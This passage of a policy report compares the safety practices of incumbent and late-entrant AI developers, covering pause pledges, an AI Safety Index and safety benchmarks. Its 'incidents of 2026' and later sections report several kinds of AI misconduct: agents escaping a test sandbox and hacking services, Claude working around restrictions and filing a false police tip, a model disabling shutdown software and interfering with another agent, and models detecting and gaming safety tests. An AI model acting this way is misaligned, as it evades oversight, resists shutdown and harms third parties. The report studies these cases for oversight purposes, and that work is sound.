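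Cotra is mainly concerned with oversight, but the same secrecy limits what followers can copy. If METR can't get a full account of how an incumbent trains its models, a start-up reading the incumbent's publications will learn even less. Voluntary openness isn't growing steadily either, as the title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) indicates.

Cotra doubts that governments will adopt total transparency, because it would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and METR is trying to develop one. Such a system could help regulators a good deal while passing much less information on to late entrants, since auditors would keep most of what they saw confidential.

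### Safety in parallel

Countries could also share safety methods without agreeing to a cap or opening their laboratories. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting and reducing dangerous abilities. They could use the government dialogue agreed after the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026 or, for less sensitive subjects, unofficial meetings of experts.

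Sheehan would share techniques that help safety far more than capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. If "25% safer" means that the chance of a disaster falls by a quarter, the small gain in capability would have to raise the reduced chance by a third to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely.

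The numbers are only illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity being compared. Tests for dangerous abilities can be risky to share, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss general approaches to testing.

Leaders could also learn safety methods from followers. Research on the dangers of frontier AI is newer in China than in the United States, but Chinese regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing models, and Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from it. A late entrant's government might therefore have useful experience to share, at least if it started regulating early.

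Talks would also show each government how well the other understood a danger. American officials could not take a Chinese assurance that companies test for some risk on trust, but serious preparation would be hard to fake in a detailed discussion. Without such contact, each side is likely to assume that the other is neglecting safety, and to hurry. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough. It contains no inspections or penalties, so it would mainly help developers that want to be careful.

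### Paying for research that rivals can use

If followers can copy safety research for free, companies may prefer to wait for someone else to do it. Safety research is mostly a best-shot good, where one success serves everyone, so companies can free-ride on it in a way they can't with a weakest-link good. Suppose the $50 million technique is worth $20 million to each of eight developers after the cost of applying it. Together they would gain $160 million, but no single company would spend $50 million to gain $20 million.

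Incumbents publish safety research today, partly to protect their products and reputations. Total transparency would weaken one of their remaining motives for doing safety research, since a company could no longer keep a safety method to itself as a selling point. One of Plan A's co-authors concedes this problem and suggests two remedies.

The first is large public subsidies for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the example, a grant of a little over $30 million would be enough to get one company to do the work, and all eight could then use it freely. Officials would have to judge which projects deserved the money, and companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary product research as safety work.

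The second is a patent of limited and variable length. An ordinary patent would let the inventor charge the other seven companies, say, $5 million each. Including its own $20 million benefit, the inventor would receive $55 million for a $50 million investment. But a poor late entrant might do without the technique, and for a weakest-link harm that is the worst company to exclude. Plan A's version would instead let the inventor deploy more capable models than its rivals for a time. That reward would cost the public no money and might attract more research, but it would relax the common limit for the patent holder. Subsidies fit a strict cap better, because late entrants could use the results immediately and no company would get an exemption.

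### When capabilities spread too

Publishing research also helps people who want to build dangerous AI in secret. Plan A compares total transparency with two more closed systems. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure site and auditors would release edited reports, but the researchers could go home and take ideas with them. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would stay inside and communicate almost nothing to the outside.

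| System | Progress in algorithms that would leak | All AI progress that a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The first column comes from the *AI 2040 transparency plan* and the other two from one of Plan A's co-authors. All the figures are rough guesses. By these estimates, moving from filtered to total transparency gives a secret project another 14 percentage points of progress and outsiders another 50 points of safety information. The designers consider this a good trade because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects.

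Plan A's main protection against leaks is to slow the invention of new algorithms and let models improve through larger training runs on monitored chips. A fixed compute cap would rule out this approach, and each published improvement in algorithms would let every developer build more capable models under the cap. Critics add that people could apply published algorithms to open-weight models they already have, and that no government could later take the knowledge back. Total transparency therefore suits Plan A much better than it suits a plain compute cap, where the selective sharing Sheehan proposes looks safer.

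Openness would also increase the number of developers. In the earlier example, eight developers with independent yearly risks of 1% had a combined risk of 7.7%. If shared safety methods halved each developer's risk, the combined risk would stay below 7.7% only with fewer than 16 developers. With 24, it would be 11.3%.

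## The view that date of entry is the wrong dividing line

Both views so far use incumbents as the standard for judging late entrants. A third view is that the date a company reached the frontier does little to predict how safely it will develop AI. The laws it is subject to and its competitors, owners and leaders matter more, and incumbents are a poor standard anyway.

Anthropic's history fits this view. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, six years after OpenAI began, and in 2023 it published its safety framework before the older companies had one. Anthropic (2026) reports that two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted broadly similar policies within months. But other newcomers have done badly. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which all started in 2023.

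Some smaller developers have also promised to halt development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42, from the United Arab Emirates, and Magic, an American start-up, among the companies with such policies. G42 is the kind of late entrant a cap might produce. But neither company has trained a model near the frontier, so they have given up little by making this promise.

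The influence of law is easier to trace, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These legal duties apply to any developer whose models are large enough, whenever it entered the market. However, the EU's AI Act, as passed, presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, no new model would reach either threshold unless legislators lowered them.

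A company's owners and leaders decide who can stop a release. OpenAI's executives can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The board and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company must also approve if the two justify going ahead largely by the risks from rivals' models. A new company could adopt either arrangement from the start.

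### How the pledges changed

A company's date of entry never changes, so it can't explain why the company would loosen its own rules. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally at danger thresholds.

Anthropic's original policy, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could fit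 two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case of that kind. Anthropic will then wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. An executive told Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also gives two practical reasons. Its quick tests of biological knowledge can no longer show that a model is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous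 either, so it is hard to persuade anyone else to stop. Some of the security that the old policy seemed to require may also be impossible without government help.

People disagree about how binding the old promise was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them.

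OpenAI had added an exception ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company reasons that such a release could change the risks everyone faces. Before making an adjustment, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

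Google DeepMind has twice softened its wording on pausing. Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that its response "may involve" a hold, and the equivalent passage in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) doesn't mention one. Google now requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a dangerous model to the public, but not before it develops the model further. It argues that some safeguards do much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) present the newer versions as improvements in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and those versions do cover more dangers, including manipulation.

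Meta (2025) promised that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The same sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* commits the company only to carrying out the measures in a table. The framework also says Meta would develop or deploy a dangerous model once safeguards are in place and validated, which implies some waiting. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", and the new version does add loss of control to the dangers covered.

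Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that its reviewers grouped rather different changes together in their verdict. Anthropic and Google clearly retreated. OpenAI gave itself a conditional exception, and Meta's change may be partly in wording.

### The incidents of 2026

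In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated in August and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

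OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a substantial overhead for safety.

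OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. One was the break-in, and the other was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, at which the company's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. So a voluntary framework seems to have had some effect even though no competitor had agreed to stop. But the effect was limited, since the pause came only after the break-in and Astra was at the top of Epoch AI's capability index by September.

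Anthropic also had problems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

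Later that month METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

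If METR is right, a late entrant with a model no more capable than Anthropic's in July 2026 would probably pose a low risk of this kind too, even with weaker safeguards. How careful a developer is would matter more for misuse and for more capable models.

### How new rivals could change incumbents

If incumbents loosen their rules because rivals might not follow similar ones, late entrants can add to the danger through the incumbents' behaviour as well as their own.

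Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay show how this could happen. The first depends on having a clear lead, which a cap would tend to remove as followers caught up. The second depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two competitors and 48% with seven, even though each newcomer is as likely to provide it as an incumbent. One careful but secretive entrant would be enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Under a low cap, models might never become capable enough for either promise to apply.

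OpenAI's exception can apply after just one developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When Google judges how much risk a release would add, it considers what similar models already offer the public. A late entrant that published the weights of a capable model with few safeguards could therefore make it easier for Google to justify a release.

If competition from the five entrants in the earlier example led each of the three incumbents to accept a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, the combined risk would rise from 7.7% to 10.5%. A survey of the entrants' own safety practices would not show that increase.

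Whether an incumbent is justified in relaxing its safeguards depends on the danger they address. Careless rivals can make its safeguards against misuse nearly pointless, but keeping its own models under control remains almost as valuable. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' weaker safeguards as a consideration in assessing safeguards against misuse, but not in assessing those for models that could automate AI research or undermine human control.

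A global cap would meet part of the incumbents' objection to stopping alone. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. A cap would place that kind of shared, verifiable limit on the size of training runs. It would not stop developers from saving money on testing and security, so an agreement would also need minimum safety rules for every developer near the cap. Anthropic recommends something similar, with outside bodies judging every frontier developer's case for safety and countries harmonising their standards.

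Carelessness could also spread from incumbents to entrants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A new company that copied the 2026 policies would also copy their exceptions.

### Why incumbents may still be safer

Incumbents' failures may look worse partly because incumbents disclose more. A company that discloses five of its ten incidents will look worse than one that discloses two of its twenty. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. METR could review Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had written one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence it uses, so it struggles to tell a secretive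 developer from a careless one.

However, companies sometimes disclose incidents out of necessity rather than virtue. A company can hardly hide an attack on another business for long, and California's law requires developers to report some serious incidents. A late entrant under a similar law might disclose as much as an incumbent.

A flawed safety programme may also be much better than none. Anthropic says its original policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 and promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. The revised policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The safeguards and reporting requirement remain even though Anthropic dropped a promise about future models. A start-up that had never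 promised to pause would have a better record of keeping its promises, but it might have no filters and nobody looking for dangerous behaviour.

Date of entry could still help predict unsafe development even if it doesn't cause it. Under a cap, many late entrants would have small budgets and inexperienced regulators, and would be trying to catch up. But a government that wanted safer developers could address those problems directly, including among incumbents. Keeping newcomers out would protect incumbents from some competition without requiring them to restore any safety pledges.

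## How far company safety practice differs today

One of the broadest comparisons of developers' safety practice is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment (6 indicators):** tests for dangerous abilities, and outside checks on those tests
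- **Current harms (9):** scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, the handling of incidents and military use
- **Safety frameworks (4):** how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds and decides what to do about them
- **Existential safety (4):** plans and research for keeping far more capable AI under control
- **Governance (4):** company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing (10):** openness about models and incidents, and conduct towards lawmakers

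The institute's staff compiled evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI policy then graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A B is worth 3.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The table adds the year each company started.

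| Company | Founded | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
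| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they have the four lowest scores. Not answering lowers a company's score in two ways, because answering is one of the 37 indicators and the answers also give reviewers more evidence to credit. Some of the difference between the highest and lowest scores therefore reflects how willing companies were to talk to the institute.

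### What separates the groups

The three leaders document how they look for dangerous abilities. They test versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse requests, and give them extra tools, to get closer to what a determined user could achieve. They also use outside testers and offer rewards to people who find flaws. xAI, which makes the Grok models, does some testing, but one reviewer found "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models can carry out AI research. The four companies with an F gave reviewers little or nothing to assess.

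The leaders' testing has gaps too. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much the model under review helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

The main divide on safety frameworks is between the five companies that have published one and the four that haven't (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral). But xAI's framework doesn't say who can decide to hold back a model, and it has no procedure for deciding on release when a threshold is breached. Reviewers gave xAI a D for frameworks, only slightly better than the D- for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have safety teams but no framework. The leaders also lost credit in this category for weakening their pledges to pause.

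Governance grades depend heavily on what a company makes public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai has no public policy and no clear governance structure, but there are no reports of it punishing a whistleblower, and reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. A published policy doesn't guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well, since reviewers found that OpenAI's record didn't match its policy.

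The order changes in the current harms domain, which relies more on how models and companies have actually behaved. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both get a C-, ahead of Meta's D-. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety and failed xAI after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Mistral also failed, with poor benchmark results.

With letter grades converted to points, the top three companies score higher than the other six by an average of about 2 points in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, 1.7 in safety frameworks, and 1.4 in current harms. So the gap is wider in the categories where reviewers mainly judge documents than in current harms, where they judge results. The gap in existential safety is only 1.2, because the best grade is a D+ and six companies fail.

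The low-scoring companies scored poorly for different reasons. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI, so the company has little reason to prepare for them. Z.ai answered the survey, has some means of responding to incidents and builds some safety research into its products, but the Future of Life Institute attributes its rating largely to Chinese regulation and criticises it for leaving the most serious risks to the government. xAI has a safety framework, but it has little influence on the company's decisions. Help with writing a framework might improve Z.ai's safety practice, but it would do little for xAI.

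### Age, size, country and law

The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, which fits the worry about late entrants. But Anthropic, the next youngest, has the highest score, and two of the oldest, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, score well below it. Across all nine companies, the correlation between founding year and score is −0.29, where −1 would mean that scores fell in perfect step with later founding and 0 would mean no such pattern. With only nine companies, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.67 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. Among the six founded before 2023, the correlation is +0.40, so the younger ones tended to score slightly higher.

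Founding year is also a crude measure of entry. Meta began as a social network and had no AI laboratory until 2013. Under a cap, the relevant date is when a developer reaches the capped level. Comparing companies at the same age may be fairer. Anthropic published its first safety framework when it was two. DeepSeek and Mistral are now three and have none, even though they could have started from other companies' frameworks. Two of the three youngest companies are therefore behind Anthropic, but few new companies can match the years of experience and strong views about safety that Anthropic's founders brought from OpenAI.

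Even a strong correlation between age and score would be hard to interpret, because young companies differ from old ones in other ways. Separating the effect of age would take pairs of companies that started at different times but are similar in size and operate in the same country under the same laws. The index has few such pairs, and they show no consistent pattern. Anthropic is six years younger than OpenAI and scores higher, while xAI is much younger than Meta and scores lower. DeepSeek scores below the older Alibaba Cloud, but it is also far smaller. The index has no European rival to compare with Mistral.

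Size alone doesn't explain the scores. xAI has one of the world's largest AI data centres and Meta is one of the world's richest companies, yet both score far below Anthropic. Country explains somewhat more. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, even though both are American and face much the same laws.

The effect of law is especially hard to isolate. The European Union has some of the strictest AI rules, yet its only company in the index, Mistral, comes last. The rules may have had too little time to work, or Mistral might score even lower without them. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators through other channels. It included a summary of Chinese law with the evidence so that reviewers would be less likely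 to mark these companies down for following a different system. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how far each reviewer allowed for this.

A company's safety practice can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute reported in the previous edition of the index, in December 2025, that xAI was sharing more about its risk assessments than before. By the summer, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh after failing, for the first time, to answer the survey. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Both companies were only half a year older, so something other than age must explain the change.

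The index is also limited as evidence about late entrants because it probably omits companies that would reach the frontier only if a cap stopped the leaders. It mainly covers companies that have, or once had, some of the most capable models, plus at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The three youngest companies in the table all managed to compete while the leaders were still scaling up, so they probably had more money and talent than many late entrants would.

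### Published test results in China

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often Chinese developers publish safety tests. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results, taken from a Reuters report:

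| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure of any kind | 813 | 94.9% |

The 9 are among the 31, so the results for the other 22 came out only after people could use the model. That delay matters most for open weights, which a developer can't recall.

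Companies that disclosed no test results may still have tested their models privately, as China Economic Review notes. If companies published results for half of the models they tested, the 31 published results would imply about 62 tested models, or 7% of the total. If they published only a tenth, they would have tested about 310, or 36%. We can't tell from the count of published results which estimate is closer to the truth.

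Private testing is especially likely in China because the law requires some testing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the security of services offered to the public before launch, and a national standard sets out how. Companies can satisfy the regulator without publishing the results. Some may also have taken part in CAICT's assessments.

Other tests may matter more for catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers, in a summary of Chinese law, that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A company could pass every compulsory assessment without checking whether its model can help make a biological weapon or evade human control.

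The way SemiAnalysis counts also makes the share look low. The nine companies had 857 releases, or about 95 each, presumably including many small or specialised versions of the same model. A company that published a thorough test of its flagship and nothing for 19 minor versions would get 5%. The figures also go back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published such results, and they include no American companies for comparison. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document safety tests for their flagship models, so there is clearly a large gap in disclosure, though not necessarily in testing.

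### How the models behave

Outsiders can partly get round the disclosure problem by testing finished models themselves. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from American and Chinese developers on 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech to self-replication. The researchers, most of them at institutes in Beijing, also tried five kinds of "jailbreak", prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

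Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, though the DeepSeek and GPT models matched them or came close. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were less consistent. Llama did well when researchers made harmful requests directly, but jailbreaks raised its failure rate several-fold or more, while they sometimes lowered Claude's. Nearly all the models handled familiar problems such as hate speech well, but did much worse when acting on their own or helping with scientific research.

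DeepSeek's good result seems to conflict with its D- for current harms in the AI Safety Index. The difference may come from the tests, since the Index's reviewers saw results from different benchmarks, or from the choice of model, since DeepSeek's models differ. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary V3.2, although the two share a basic design and size. They take this as evidence that pushing for stronger reasoning can weaken safety training. DeepSeek may also have put less safety work into Speciale, and a single pair of models isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Either way, a good result for a developer's main model doesn't show that its other releases are safe.

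A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are. The second-ranked model could be almost as safe as the leader or half as safe. *ForesightSafety Bench* combines so many risks that two models with similar overall ranks might fail in completely different ways.

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that no model came first in every category of the most severe risks. It used a toolkit from Shanghai AI Lab that combines more than 20 sets of safety tests and can use a specially trained AI model to judge the answers. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the top-ranked models overall but came last on manipulation, while some models with low overall rankings led in individual categories. For a weakest-link harm such as misuse, the worst result in the relevant category matters more than the average.

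All groups of models were less safe when a request included a picture, and closed models' safety lead over open ones grew. Many late entrants would probably release open weights, so text-only tests may understate how far behind they are. Anyone can rerun *DeepSight*, which is an advantage over the index's confidential grades, but its AI judge can make mistakes and developers can train their models on public tests.

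The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a much larger difference. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The comparison mixes progress over time with differences between models, so it doesn't show how incumbents and followers compare at the same point in time. It does suggest that a late entrant's model could be much easier to jailbreak if its safeguards were even six months out of date.

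#### Misuse and loss of control

Concordia AI has tracked frontier AI risks repeatedly since 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduced Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models from 15 leading developers in China and elsewhere. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Unlike companies' own reports, it applies the same approach to every developer.

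In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. That fits the AI Safety Index, where even the best companies get a D+ for existential safety. Late entrants might therefore fall behind on preventing misuse as safeguards improve. They would have less catching up to do on loss of control, because the leaders haven't solved the problem.

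In August Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed an important threshold. This needn't contradict the May finding. If safeguards halved the share of harmful requests that succeed, but a new ability made each success ten times as dangerous, the overall danger would still rise fivefold. Concordia also launched a second version of its platform in July, so the figures before and after may not be fully comparable.

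AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) gives more detail on loss of control. It describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing that took no money from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But after a warning that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

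That difference suggests a simple precaution, but it depends on every customer remembering to include the instruction. In another test, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite an order not to interfere. AsiaOne gives no results for American models on the same tests, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents worked around restrictions in 2026. The tests therefore show that DeepSeek has a problem, but they don't show that it is worse than the incumbents'.

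#### Government tests

In July, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, and the UK institute published a joint assessment of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 model could carry out cyberattacks, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the assessment didn't name.

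These scores measure hacking ability, so they don't show how carefully Moonshot develops its models. If anything, the low score means Kimi K3 could do less damage than an American model with equally weak safeguards. A cap would gradually remove this protection, because followers' abilities would catch up while their safeguards might not. Testing both groups' safeguards would be a better way to judge that danger.

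Comparable results for American models may become harder to find. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes reports that the administration had told the testing body to stop publishing assessments of leading models' capabilities. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared about six weeks later. If the government publishes results for Chinese models but withholds them for American ones, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a weakness is unique to followers.

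The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee isn't neutral, because it wants Americans to have a domestic alternative to these models, but the detection problem is real and affects models from every country.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects a test may behave better than in normal use. AsiaOne notes that the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise Fangcun's tests. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models' awareness of tests rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models. In its reasoning during one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

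Models' ability to recognise tests complicates comparisons over time as well as between countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each misbehave 20% of the time in normal use, but only 2% of the time when they recognise a test. If the first never recognises tests and the second recognises half of them, the first will score 20% and the second 11%, making the second look almost twice as safe. Older comparisons may therefore have made American models look safer than they were, and some of the recent improvement in Chinese models may reflect better test recognition rather than safer behaviour.

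The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that few independent laboratories systematically test Chinese models, because researchers developed most existing evaluations around OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes Neo Research as one of the few that do. A late entrant from a country with no such laboratory might get even less scrutiny.

### Which gaps are large, small or unmeasured

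The clearest large gap is in practices that outsiders can inspect, such as documented tests for dangerous abilities, safety frameworks and clear decision rules. If a cap took effect now, inspectors would find much more to examine at Anthropic or OpenAI than at followers such as DeepSeek or Mistral. They would have to ask the followers for evidence that may be unpublished or may not exist.

The gap between good Chinese models and American ones seems fairly small on familiar content risks, though it varies with the model and the test. The gap on loss of control also looks small, but that is less reassuring because nobody does well. Resistance to determined misuse probably varies much more, as the 40-fold difference in effort suggests, but no public comparison of leaders and followers gives a reliable figure.

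Some of the most important differences aren't publicly measured. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights, so the Future of Life Institute can't assess it. The least careful developer matters most for harms like theft, so even a careful ranking of published policies could miss the company most likely to let a dangerous model be stolen. The institute also admits that its method may undervalue safety culture, such as whether staff raise problems and managers listen.

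Neither the index nor SemiAnalysis's count includes any developer from the Gulf states or India. Chinese and French companies are the closest available substitutes, but they developed in countries that already had many experienced AI researchers and some AI regulation. A new developer without either might do worse on safety than DeepSeek or Mistral, or better if the agreement that let it reach the frontier required safety tests that those companies have never had to publish.

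## Which safety methods can be copied, and at what cost

An agreement could require every new developer to run safety tests, but each developer would still need someone who knows how to run them. A start-up could download some parts of a safety programme in an afternoon, while others require experienced staff, special facilities or a willingness to lose money.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is the easiest safety method to copy. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model on these pairs until it refuses similar requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this to a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples. Training took ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $7 at $5 per chip-hour. The share of harmful questions to which the model gave harmful answers fell from 60.4%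 to 0.8%.

However, the safety training lowered the model's average score on three maths and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on a different set of examples, with longer reasoning before each refusal, lowered the score only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

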